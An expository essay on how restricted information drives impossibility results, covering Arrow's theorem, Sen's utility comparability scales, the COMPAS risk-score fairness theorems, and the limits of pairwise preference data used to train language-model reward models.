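# Can more information dissolve impossibility theorems? Comparable utilities, causal fairness criteria and feedback for AI training

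## Arrow's theorem, the fairness theorems and the information they exclude

An impossibility theorem proves that no procedure of some general kind can meet every condition on a list, even though each condition looks modest by itself. In the best-known one in the social sciences, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method for combining several people's rankings of some options into a single group ranking can satisfy a few requirements that most people would want of a voting system. In 2016 and 2017, researchers proved similar theorems about risk scores, the numbers that courts, lenders and doctors use to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime, miss a payment or have a disease. They showed that several reasonable tests of whether a score treats two groups fairly are incompatible, except in special cases.

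Arrow's theorem concerns methods that use people's rankings but not how strongly they feel. The fairness theorems concern tests that use frequencies, such as how many people in each group got a high score and how many of those went on to reoffend. The economist Amartya Sen argued that much of the problem Arrow found comes from how little information the methods use, and some researchers on algorithmic fairness have similarly proposed adding information about causes. Developers of AI chatbots face a version of the same issue, because they train their models partly on records of which of two answers somebody preferred.

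### From several rankings to one

The oldest example is a puzzle about majority voting that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Three people rank three options, A, B and C, from best to worst:

- Person 1: A, B, C
- Person 2: B, C, A
- Person 3: C, A, B

If the group votes on two options at a time, A beats B because persons 1 and 3 prefer it, and B beats C because persons 1 and 2 prefer it. But C beats A, because persons 2 and 3 prefer C. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each person's ranking is consistent. Whichever option the group chooses, two of its three members prefer the same alternative to it. And if the winner of one vote then faces the remaining option, the outcome depends on which pair is voted on first. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, A wins if it is between B and C, and B wins if it is between A and C.

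Condorcet and his successors examined voting methods individually and listed their faults. Arrow instead wrote down properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods have them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains. A "method" is any function that takes one ranking from each person, ties allowed, and returns a verdict on how the group ranks the options. He asked for the following properties.

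- Unrestricted domain: the method returns a verdict for every possible combination of individual rankings. Counting ties, there are 13 ways to rank three options, so for three people the method has to cope with 13³ = 2,197 combinations.
- A complete and transitive social ranking: the verdict compares every pair of options, and if it puts x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it puts x at least as high as z. Circles are out.
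- Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- Independence: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows in every case, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options and a finite group of at least two people, no method has all of these properties.

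Majority voting violates the second condition, as Condorcet's example shows. Independence is the least familiar condition, and the Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, shows what it rules out. With three options, the count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place. In Condorcet's example every option collects three points, so the group is indifferent between A and C. Now suppose the rankings are instead B, A, C for person 1, C, A, B for person 2, and B, C, A for person 3. Person 1 still prefers A to C, and the other two still prefer C to A. But A now has two points and C has three, so the group ranks C above A. Independence forbids the group's ranking of A and C from changing only because people moved B. The Borda count has some justification here, since a person who places B between A and C may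 well care more about the difference between A and C than a person who places them side by side. The count uses position in the ranking as a rough stand-in for strength of feeling, which Arrow's methods never receive directly.

People disagree about how much the theorem should trouble anyone who believes in democracy. The political scientist William Riker took it to mean that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others reply that some of the conditions are too demanding, and Arrow himself conceded part of this. For example, if a group is dividing a pie and everybody cares only about the size of their own slice, the method doesn't need to handle people who want less pie.

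### Why a risk score fails one fairness test or another

The fairness theorems grew out of a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that about the same share of Black and white defendants rated high-risk did reoffend. Both were right about the numbers. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains why the two findings occur together.

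Four quantities are measured within each group. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that reoffends (in data like these, that usually means a new arrest). The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders without a high-risk rating. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend. Northpointe's test, "predictive parity", requires the same PPV in both groups. "Error rate balance", which ProPublica's figures fail, requires the same FPR and the same FNR.

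Take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags a fraction 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. Correct flags are a fraction PPV of all flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiply the two to get the number of wrong flags, then divide by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

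This equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any group and any tool that flags somebody correctly. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only p can vary on the right-hand side, so the false positive rates must differ whenever the base rates do. Suppose PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of a thousand people each.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
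| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 210 |
| All flags | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | about 0.13 |

Someone in the first group who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as such a person in the second group. A court could equalize these two rates by using different cut-offs for the two groups, but then PPV or FNR would have to differ between them.

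The COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed cover 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with recorded base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these base rates and equal PPV and FNR, the formula gives a false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The gap that ProPublica reported was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, and a lower FNR raises the FPR.

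Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores that are themselves probabilities, so the conflict doesn't come from dividing scores into "high" and "low". Their first condition, calibration within groups, requires that 60% of the people in each group who get a score of 0.6 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The other two, the balance conditions, require the average score to be the same in both groups among reoffenders, and also among non-reoffenders.

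Simple algebra shows why calibration conflicts with the balance conditions. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate p. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x that of non-reoffenders. The balance conditions make y and x the same in both groups. Then p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to p(1 − y) = (1 − p)x. As p increases, the left side never falls and the right side never rises. Two different base rates can therefore both satisfy the equation only if both sides are always zero. That requires y = 1 and x = 0, so every reoffender gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0.

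The two exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates. With equal base rates, giving everyone the same score can pass all three tests, though such a score is no use to a judge. For a yes-or-no flag, the first exception is slightly wider. A tool can pass all three tests without predicting perfectly if it never flags anyone wrongly, which gives a PPV of 1 and an FPR of 0 in both groups, and misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are close to equal or the prediction is close to perfect. The argument also covers a human judge's estimates, since it doesn't assume that a computer produced the scores.

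*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers on educational and employment tests had proposed several definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s, well before the dispute over COMPAS, and found that they could not all hold at once. To the requirements of equal score distributions within each outcome and equal meaning of a given score, the paper adds a third, that scores have the same distribution in both groups overall. It proves that when base rates differ, no informative but imperfect score can meet any two of the three. It also proves that whenever the two groups' features have different distributions, passing any finite list of tests leaves some further test that fails. This second result is less alarming than it sounds, because a difference in the average of almost any function of the features counts as a failed test, and few people would regard all such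 differences as unfair.

### What a rule may use

In economics, a rule's informational basis is the information it may use. Fleurbaey (2003), in *On the informational basis of social choice*, credits the notion to Sen and to Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, who developed it in the 1970s. Economists specify what a rule may use by listing the inputs it must treat alike. For example, a university can require blind marking by stating that two exam scripts that differ only in the name at the top must get the same mark.

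To apply this to Arrow's theorem, we start with a richer input than Arrow allowed, called a utility profile. It is a table with one number for each person and option, measuring how good the option is for that person. Here are two profiles for two people and two options.

| | Ann in x | Ann in y | Ben in x | Ben in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | 10 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Second profile | 10 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

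If the numbers are taken at face value, moving from x to y lowers Ann's utility by 1 and raises Ben's by 7 in the first profile, but lowers Ann's by 9 and raises Ben's by 1 in the second. Ann prefers x and Ben prefers y in both, so a rule that uses only rankings must give the same result for both. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, describes this as sorting all possible profiles into groups and requiring the same result for every profile in a group. For Arrow's methods, two profiles belong in the same group whenever applying an increasing function to each person's numbers, possibly a different one for each person, turns the first profile into the second. These functions can change the gaps between Ann's numbers but not her order of preference. Sen's framework for social choice consists largely of varying which functions are allowed.

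Whether "face value" means anything in that table is contested. Arrow wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. He was following the economics of his day. According to Sen's *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), utilitarian economists from Jeremy Bentham onwards had freely compared one person's gains with another's losses, until Lionel Robbins and others persuaded the profession in the 1930s that such comparisons had no scientific basis. That left economists with each person's ranking, the kind of information a ballot paper records.

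Fleurbaey points out that independence restricts information too. He pictures a filter that screens the data before the rule compares two options, and independence removes everything about the other options. Combined with the restriction to rankings, independence leaves only a list of who prefers which option in each pair. In Condorcet's example, each of the three lists has two people preferring one option and one preferring the other.

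The fairness tests also exclude some information. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of group, outcome and prediction. With two groups, two outcomes and a yes-or-no prediction, that distribution consists of eight frequencies. If two lenders have the same eight frequencies, any oblivious test must pass both or fail both, even if one turns people down for missed payments and the other for living in the wrong neighbourhood. The conditions in the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues are all oblivious. A wider class, the observational criteria, may also use the frequencies of applicants' features, such as income or address, but these frequencies still don't determine what would have happened to an applicant had something about her been different. Criteria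 that depend on such counterfactuals are called causal criteria.

The reasons for leaving information out differ between the two fields. Arrow excluded comparisons between people because he thought them meaningless. Hardt and colleagues give more practical reasons. The workings of a commercial score are often secret, and going beyond the frequencies requires causal assumptions or subjective readings of particular features, which they preferred to avoid. The restriction on information is a premise of Arrow's theorem and limits every method the theorem covers, whereas in the fairness theorems it is part of the criteria themselves, which conflict because of arithmetic about a single population.

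### Training a language model from preferences

Developers first train a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, to predict the next word in a vast body of text. To make its answers helpful, they usually train it further on human preferences. In the standard method, people read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, which gives a pairwise comparison. The developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to many thousands of these comparisons, so that it gives higher scores to the answers people tended to choose. This requires a statistical assumption about how choices relate to scores. Finally, they train the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The comparisons often come from many different people and record only which answer each person preferred. They don't record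 how much better it was, what the person liked about it, or how one person's satisfaction compares with another's, even though the resulting scores look like measurements of how good an answer is. Developers could collect some of this information too, but how much that would change the objective they can train on is an open question.

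## Measurable and comparable utilities, and the rules each permits

Arrow's methods start from one ranking per person. In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Sen started from a utility profile instead. He called his new kind of rule a social welfare functional. It is a function that takes any utility profile and returns a complete and transitive group ranking of the options.

Arrow's other conditions need little rewording. Pareto now requires the group to rank x above y if everyone gives x a higher number than y. Independence requires that two profiles with the same numbers for x and y produce the same group ranking of x and y, whatever the numbers for other options. This is weaker than Arrow's condition, which lets the group ranking of x and y depend only on how each person ranks x against y. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, points out that Arrow's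 condition combines the new one with the restriction to rankings. We can therefore lift that restriction and keep independence.

Take three people and two options.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option x | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Option y | 3 | 5 | 3 |

The utilitarian rule adds up each row and picks x, which totals 15 against 11 for y. The maximin rule compares only the lowest number in each row, so it picks y, where the worst-off person has 3 rather than 2. Majority voting also picks y, because persons 2 and 3 are better off under it. Whether any of these verdicts is meaningful depends on which features of the numbers reflect people's utilities and which reflect only an arbitrary choice of scale.

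### What the numbers may mean

Temperature has the same problem. Ratios between temperatures depend on the scale, so 20°C is not meaningfully "twice as warm" as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, these temperatures are 68 and 50. On both scales, though, the step from 10°C to 20°C is as large as the step from 20°C to 30°C.

Sen applied this idea to utility through invariance conditions. Each condition specifies which changes to the utility numbers must leave the group ranking unchanged. The more changes a condition covers, the less information from the profile the rule can use. In the main conditions below, u stands for any of person i's utility numbers, and every multiplier is positive.

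| Scale | Permitted change | What keeps its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparability | A separate increasing function for each person | Each person's ranking |
| Cardinal, no comparability | aᵢu + bᵢ, with separate aᵢ and bᵢ for each person | Also the relative size of one person's own gains and losses |
| Level comparability | One increasing function for everybody | Who is better off than whom |
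| Unit comparability | au + bᵢ, with a common a and separate bᵢ | Whose gain or loss is larger |
| Full comparability | au + b, with a common a and b | Both levels and gains |
| Ratio scale | au, with a common a | Also the distance from a fixed zero |

Arrow's theorem uses an ordinal scale without comparability, on which person 1's utilities of 9 and 3 could just as well be 4 and 3, or 1,000 and −50.

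A cardinal scale also lets us compare the sizes of one person's gains. Economists usually derive such numbers from choices under risk. If person 1 is indifferent between y for certain and a coin toss between x and a third option, her utility for y is halfway between her utilities for the other two. But each person's scale has its own unit and zero, so multiplying person 1's numbers by 0.1 represents her preferences equally well. The sums then become 6.9 for x and 8.3 for y, which reverses the utilitarian ranking.

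Level comparability lets us say that person 1 in x is better off than person 2 in y. To preserve such comparisons, we must apply the same increasing function to everyone's numbers. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) gives formulas for how many profiles a rule can then distinguish, leaving ties aside. For three people and two options, there are 8 combinations of individual preferences but 720 possible orders of the six numbers. A common function can still change the gaps between them. If every 9 becomes a 6 and every 2 becomes a 0, the six numbers stay in the same order, but the sum now favours y by 11 to 10.

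Unit comparability lets us say that person 1 gains more from x than person 2 loses. We must multiply everyone's numbers by the same factor, but we may add a different constant for each person. Adding 5 to both of person 3's numbers leaves every gain and loss unchanged. But person 3 is then no longer the worst off, and the lowest number becomes 4 in x and 3 in y, so maximin now ranks x above y instead of below it.

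Under full comparability, everyone's utilities must be rescaled by the same multiplier and shifted by the same constant, so neither the utilitarian nor the maximin verdict can change. A ratio scale also fixes the zero. Roberts suggests that zero could mark an independent norm, which would help in judging population growth, since adding people might be desirable if their utility is above it.

A fixed zero makes it meaningful to multiply utilities, as John Nash did with people's gains from a bargain. In the example, the products are 72 for x and 45 for y. Subtracting 2 from all six numbers, which full comparability permits, changes the products to 0 and 3 and so reverses their order. If all utilities are positive, the order stays the same even when each person's utilities are multiplied by a different positive number. Multiplying person 1's numbers by 0.1, for instance, divides both products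 by ten. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that a shared zero is already information that people have in common, even when their units are not comparable.

The next table collects what these changes do to the utilitarian and maximin verdicts.

| Change | x | y | Sum favours | Minimum favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 4, 2 | 3, 5, 3 | x, 15 to 11 | y, 3 to 2 |
| Person 1 multiplied by 0.1 | 0.9, 4, 2 | 0.3, 5, 3 | y, 8.3 to 6.9 | x, 0.9 to 0.3 |
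| 5 added to person 3 | 9, 4, 7 | 3, 5, 8 | x, 20 to 16 | x, 4 to 3 |
| For everybody, 9 becomes 6 and 2 becomes 0 | 6, 4, 0 | 3, 5, 3 | y, 11 to 10 | y, 3 to 0 |
| Everybody doubled, then 1 added | 19, 9, 5 | 7, 11, 7 | x, 33 to 25 | y, 7 to 5 |

Majority voting picks y in every row, since none of these changes alters anybody's preference. But with three or more options it can produce Condorcet's cycles, so it doesn't always return a ranking.

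### Why cardinal utility alone does not help

Sen proved in 1970 that if each person's utility is cardinal but we cannot compare one person's with another's, no social welfare functional satisfies Arrow's conditions. Knowing how strongly people feel therefore does not by itself remove the impossibility, and the common summary that Arrow's theorem depends on ordinal utility is wrong.

Without comparability, the size of a person's gap is meaningful only relative to that person's other gaps. But each person has just one gap between two options, and independence excludes all other options from the comparison. Person 1's gap of 6 therefore can't be compared with the gaps of 1 for the other two, even though it looks so much larger that the summary is tempting.

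The proof makes this exact. Suppose somebody has utility s for x and t for y, and we would like her numbers to be s′ and t′ instead. If s and t differ and the new pair is in the same order, we multiply her whole scale by a and add b, where

a = (s′ − t′)/(s − t) and b = s′ − as.

The multiplier is positive because the two differences have the same sign, so the change is permitted. For example, a = 1/6 and b = 2.5 turn person 1's 9 and 3 into 4 and 3. If s and t are equal, then so are s′ and t′, and adding a constant is enough.

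Take any two profiles in which each person's preference between x and y is the same, however different the numbers. We rescale the first profile, one person at a time, until its numbers for x and y match those in the second. The group ranking stays the same, because a rule for cardinal utilities without comparability has to ignore such rescaling. The rescaled profile and the second profile now have the same numbers for x and y, so by independence the group ranks x and y the same way in both. The group's ranking of x and y therefore depends only on each person's preference between them. This is Arrow's original independence condition, and his theorem then leaves only dictatorship.

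The proof leaves open whether a weaker independence condition would help. We might let the group's ranking of any three options depend on people's utilities for all three, so that each person has two utility gaps to compare. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) show that this does not help if there are at least four options, using an argument Julian Blau had made about Arrow's own framework.

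Suppose two profiles have the same numbers for x and y, and let c and d be two other options. We can build a third profile that matches the first on x, y and c, and the second on x, y and d. By the three-option condition, the third profile must give the same ranking of x and y as both the first and the second. So the first two profiles give the same ranking of x and y, and the seemingly weaker condition is as strong as the original.

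Cardinal utilities can still affect the outcome under a rule that drops independence, such as one that rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best.

### If we can compare gains

Unit comparability removes the impossibility. The utilitarian rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions in their new form, and its rankings don't depend on who is better off than whom. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that it is the only such rule that also satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto. Anonymity means that swapping two people's utilities makes no difference. Strong Pareto means that an option ranks higher if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and that two options rank equally if everybody is equally well off in both.

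Their proof adapts an argument by the mathematician John Milnor and uses only lists of numbers, without mentioning what the options are. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) states the theorem that allows this. If a rule accepts every profile, satisfies independence and treats two options as equal whenever everybody is equally well off in both, then it ranks options by applying a single ranking to their lists of utilities, regardless of the options' names or other features.

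We can show that x must beat y in the example by comparing both with a third list, w = (7, 3, 1). w has the same total as y, and everybody is worse off in w than in x.

1. Put both lists in increasing order, which anonymity allows. Then w becomes (1, 3, 7) and y becomes (3, 3, 5).
2. In each position, subtract the smaller of the two entries from both lists. The amounts are 1, 3 and 5. Unit comparability allows a different constant for each person, so this cannot change how the lists compare. They are now (0, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 0).
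3. The two lists contain the same numbers in a different order, so by anonymity they are equally good.

So w and y are equally good. Since everybody is better off in x than in w, x is better than y. Repeating the same procedure, at most as many times as there are people, shows that any two lists with equal sums are equally good.

Without anonymity, people's utilities may carry different weights. The rule must multiply each person's utility by a fixed nonnegative weight and add the results, and at least two weights must be positive. With weights of 1, 4 and 4, for example, y beats x by 35 to 33. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so a group that accepts every condition except anonymity could still disagree about the table. The theorem also doesn't settle how to rank options whose weighted sums are equal. Roberts notes that features of the options other than utility can decide such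 ties. D'Aspremont and Gevers close this gap by requiring continuity, which means that small changes in utilities never cause an abrupt change in the ranking.

Unit comparability also assumes that we know the relative sizes of people's gains and losses, not just their order. Suppose we know only that person 1 gains more from x than either of the others loses. The sum of utilities favours x if person 1 gains 6 and the others lose 1 each, but it favours y if person 1 gains only 1.5 and their losses stay the same.

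With enough other options, we could fill this gap. Suppose some option z would give person 2 a utility of 6, and we can tell that her step from 5 to 6 is as large as person 3's loss. The losses of persons 2 and 3 together then equal person 2's step from 4 to 6, which we can compare directly with person 1's gain.

Roberts points out that this lets information about z into the comparison of x and y. The usual theorem permits this because its independence condition applies only to the final utility numbers, not to the judgements behind them. He shows that if independence applied to the judgements too, the only rules left would give equal weight to two people and none to anybody else. In a society of many millions, such a rule would be little better than dictatorship.

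### If we can compare levels

Suppose instead that we can tell who is better off than whom but cannot compare gains. We can still escape the impossibility, since the maximin rule satisfies Arrow's conditions in their new form. But Blackorby and Bossert report that anonymity, Pareto and continuity leave only positional rules, which compare options by the utility of whoever holds a fixed position in the order from best-off to worst-off. In the example with three people, there are three such rules: x ranks higher if we use the best-off position (9 to 5) or the middle one (4 to 3), and y ranks higher if we use the worst-off (3 to 2). Roberts adds that without anonymity, the choice of whose utility to use may also depend on who the people are.

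Getting from positional rules to maximin requires a view about equity. According to Roberts, who credits the result to Peter Hammond and Steven Strasnick, it is enough to give people with lower utility at least as much weight as people with higher utility. This requirement excludes every position except the lowest. Economists often call maximin Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, although Rawls applied his principle to resources such as income and liberties, not utility.

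Maximin ignores improvements for anyone except the worst-off, so it treats (2, 4, 9) and (2, 4, 5) as equally good, which violates strong Pareto. Leximin fixes this by comparing the worst-off people in the two options first, then the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on until it finds a difference. But leximin is not continuous. It ranks (2, 4, 9) above (2, 4, 5), yet raising the lowest utility in the second list from 2 to 2.001 would reverse the ranking.

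d'Aspremont and Gevers reach leximin from a much weaker view about equity. They add a condition called separability, according to which people who are equally well off in both options should not affect how the group ranks them. Now suppose that only two people disagree about x and y, and that one of them is worse off than the other in both. In increasing order, their four utilities are the worse-off person's lower and higher numbers, followed by the better-off person's lower and higher numbers. Some increasing function turns any four numbers in this order into any other four. So if we can compare only levels, a gain of 1 for the worse-off person against a loss of 1,000 for the other must get the same verdict as a gain of 1,000 against a loss of 1.

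The verdict cannot always be a tie, because a slightly larger gain for the worse-off person would have to break it. So in every such conflict, the rule must side with the worse-off person, or in every such conflict it must side with the better-off person. Anyone who wants to avoid always siding with the better-off person therefore has to accept leximin.

Leximin's priority for the worst-off also extends to conflicts with many people. Suppose three people have utilities (1, 100, 100), and the worse-off person wins every conflict between two people. Then (1.5, 4, 100) is an improvement, because only persons 1 and 2 disagree and person 1 is worse off. Moving from there to (2, 4, 3) is a further improvement, because only persons 1 and 3 disagree and person 1 is again worse off. Together, the two changes raise person 1's utility by 1 and lower the others' by 96 and 97.

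d'Aspremont and Gevers observe that utilitarianism and leximin share all the conditions in their characterisations except the one about information. With independence, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and the minimal view about equity in place, unit comparability leads to the sum and level comparability to leximin. It would be a mistake to conclude that a society should follow leximin because gains are hard to measure. The two economists reject this inference themselves, since they doubt that comparing levels would cost much less than comparing gains. Once we allow comparisons between people at all, they think, the natural assumption is full comparability.

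### What full comparability still rules out

Full comparability permits the weighted and unweighted utilitarian rules, the positional rules, leximin, and some compromises between them. One family of rules sorts people from worst-off to best-off, multiplies each person's utility by a weight that depends on their position, and adds up the results. Such a rule chooses y in the example if the weight on the worst-off person is greater than the weight on the middle person plus four times the weight on the best-off. Equal weights give the utilitarian rule, and putting all the weight on the lowest position gives maximin.

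Separability excludes most of these compromises. Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1 from worst-off to best-off, and the choice is between giving two people (8, 8) or (4, 15), with a third person unaffected. If the third person has 0, the equal option scores higher, 24 to 23. If she has 20, the unequal option scores higher, 62 to 60. Her utility affects the ranking because it changes the other two people's positions and therefore their weights. Someone who cares about inequality across the whole society might accept this.

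According to Blackorby and Bossert, a rule for groups of three or more that satisfies separability, anonymity, strong Pareto and the minimal view about equity must either be leximin or follow the sum of utilities whenever the sums differ. Replacing the view about equity with continuity leaves only the utilitarian rule.

Roberts objects that full comparability is restrictive even without separability. Suppose a two-person group judges (10, 10) to be exactly as good as (8, 14), so it would accept a loss of 2 for one person in exchange for a gain of 4 for the other. Full comparability permits us to halve all four numbers and add 5, which leaves (10, 10) unchanged and turns (8, 14) into (9, 12). It also permits us to double them and subtract 10, which turns (8, 14) into (6, 18). The group must therefore judge all of these lists equally good, and accept a gain of twice the loss as exact compensation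 whether the resulting inequality is small or large.

Full comparability doesn't allow a rule that tolerates small inequalities and becomes stricter as they grow, although many people would want one. It also doesn't allow a rule to react to how well off the whole group is, because adding the same constant to everybody's utility must not change the ranking. These restrictions don't matter to a utilitarian, or to a supporter of maximin, who gives the worst-off absolute priority, but they do affect people whose views lie between the two.

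It also affects people who care about things other than utility. Suppose the group gives y a bonus of 5 because y involves less coercion. In the original table, y then wins by 16 to 15. If all the utilities are doubled, x wins by 30 to 27, because the bonus is a fixed number on a scale with no fixed unit. Such a bonus can conflict with Pareto, but Roberts shows that dropping Pareto isn't enough to allow it. Under full comparability, features such as coercion can change how much weight different people's utilities get, or they can settle the matter regardless of utility, but the group cannot trade them off against utility as a separate consideration. With unit comparability alone, they cannot even change the weights.

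Richer scales permit more rules. On a ratio scale, a group can add up the square roots of people's utilities, assuming these are not negative. For two people, (10, 10) is then exactly as good as about (8, 12.2) or about (6, 15.0). A loss of 2 for one person requires a gain of 2.2 for the other, but a loss of 4 requires a gain of 5.0, so the gain required per unit lost rises as inequality grows. Blackorby and Bossert report that with anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and separability, a ratio scale allows only sums of powers of utility, possibly with extra weight on negative values.

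If the scale has a fixed unit but no fixed zero, the same conditions allow the sum and sums of exponentials, such as the total of −e^(−u). In the three-person table, this total is higher for y (−0.11) than for x (−0.15). Multiplying all six utilities by 0.1 reverses the ranking, with −1.90 for x and −2.09 for y, so the rule makes sense only if the unit has a meaning of its own. On a ratio scale, doubling everybody's utility must leave the ranking unchanged, so the group's attitude to inequality can depend on proportions but not on absolute amounts.

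### Estimating a richer scale

Roberts's reply to his own criticism depends on why the information is missing. If it makes no sense to say that one person gains more than another, the restrictions still apply. But Roberts argues that if the statement makes sense and we just don't know whether it is true, we can estimate the missing numbers from what we do know.

The Borda count is a crude estimate of this kind. A utilitarian who knows only each person's ranking has no reason to expect the gap between one pair of neighbouring options to be larger than the gap between another, so she treats all such gaps as equal and adds up the points. With only x and y to choose from, y gets 2 points and x gets 1.

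If she can also compare levels, she can do better. Following a suggestion of Sen's, she ranks all the positions in the table together and gives 0 points to the lowest level, 1 to the next, and so on. The levels 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 get 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Now x has 4 + 2 + 0 = 6 and y has 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, so she chooses x. Leximin chooses y from the same information about levels. The two methods differ because she treats the levels as evidence about gains, while the characterisations of leximin assume that gains have no place in the ranking. Her method violates independence, because with more options the points for x and y would depend on people's levels in those options too.

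Roberts also shows how to obtain an absolute scale from money. A person's utility number is the income that, in fixed benchmark circumstances, including a state of health, would leave her exactly as well off as she is in a given option. In his example, a rule adds up two people's incomes and the squares of their incomes, so that (1, 5) and (3, 4) both score 32. On a ratio scale this rule would be useless, because the ranking would change with the unit. If we halve all the numbers, (3, 4) wins by 9.75 to 9.5, and if we double them, (1, 5) wins by 116 to 114. Income does have a fixed unit, so a group could use the rule if it agreed to treat equal benchmark incomes as equal utilities. Roberts admits that this is a conjecture about how income relates to utility. And if facts about an option, such as people's incomes and health, are evidence about their utilities, requiring a rule to handle every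 profile for the same options no longer makes sense.

Sen emphasises that we may be able to compare people's utilities only roughly, and that rough comparisons are often enough to settle a particular choice. In the three-person table, x raises person 1's utility by 6 and lowers the others' by 1 each. If we are unsure how to convert one person's units into another's, x still has the larger sum as long as a unit for person 2 and a unit for person 3 are each worth less than three units for person 1. Sen's approach ranks two options only if their order is the same under every conversion rate we consider possible, so it leaves some pairs unranked. Roberts suggests attaching probabilities to the conversion rates. A cautious group could then rank x above y if x very probably has the larger sum, and a bolder one could always choose the option with the larger expected sum.

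## Whether interpersonal comparison is necessary

Comparing people's welfare is one way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result, and for decades many economists believed it was the only way.

1. A group needs a complete and transitive ranking for every utility profile, and the ranking should respect Pareto.
2. The ranking of two options should depend only on people's utilities in those two options, as independence requires.
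3. Nobody should be a dictator.
4. If utilities are not comparable between people, no rule satisfies all of this.
5. So a group has to compare people's welfare.

The fourth step is Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension of it to cardinal utilities. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject part of the first three steps or find a kind of utility scale that the theorem doesn't cover.

Arrow himself encouraged people to overlook the independence condition. Baccelli quotes Arrow's 1951 restatement of the theorem, that without interpersonal comparisons the only satisfactory methods are "either imposed or dictatorial". An imposed method ranks some options in a fixed order whatever people want. Sen showed that cardinal utility by itself does not seem to avoid the impossibility, so he looked to comparability for a way out. By the mid-1970s, the claim that comparisons are necessary had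 become a slogan. Hammond (1976), in *Why ethical measures of inequality need interpersonal comparisons*, argued plainly that without them the only possible social orderings are dictatorial, so there can be no ethical measure of inequality.

Paul Samuelson disagreed. He and Abram Bergson had based a theory of welfare on functions that rank ways of dividing goods, and he maintained that such a function could use people's preferences alone without making anyone a dictator. His critics answered with a new theorem about a single set of preferences. Independence does not restrict a single set, because it only links the group's rankings under different sets of preferences. They replaced it with neutrality, which says that if each person ranks z against w the same way they rank x against y, the group must too.

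Samuelson replied with an example in which person 1 has 100 chocolates and person 2 has none. Suppose we think it would be better to move 50 to person 2. Person 1 prefers the original division and person 2 prefers the new one. They would disagree in the same way about moving all 100, so neutrality requires us to approve of that too. One mild judgement in favour of sharing therefore makes person 2 a dictator, who wins every conflict. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, conclude that Samuelson was right, though he argued his case badly. His critics had wrongly treated neutrality as part of what it means to use only preferences.

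### Three rules without comparable utilities

The Borda count uses only rankings. Suppose three people rank x, y, z and two rank y, z, x, with 2, 1 and 0 points for the three places as before. Those two then move z to last place.

| | Three people | Two people | Points for x | Points for y | Points for z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | x, y, z | y, z, x | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| After | x, y, z | y, x, z | 8 | 7 | 0 |

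At first y beats x by 7 to 6. Afterwards x beats y by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y. This violates independence, but the count satisfies Arrow's other conditions. It ranks the options whatever people prefer, respects Pareto and has no dictator. It also doesn't need comparable utilities, because a person's points for an option depend on how many options she ranks below it, and applying an increasing function to her utility numbers doesn't change that.

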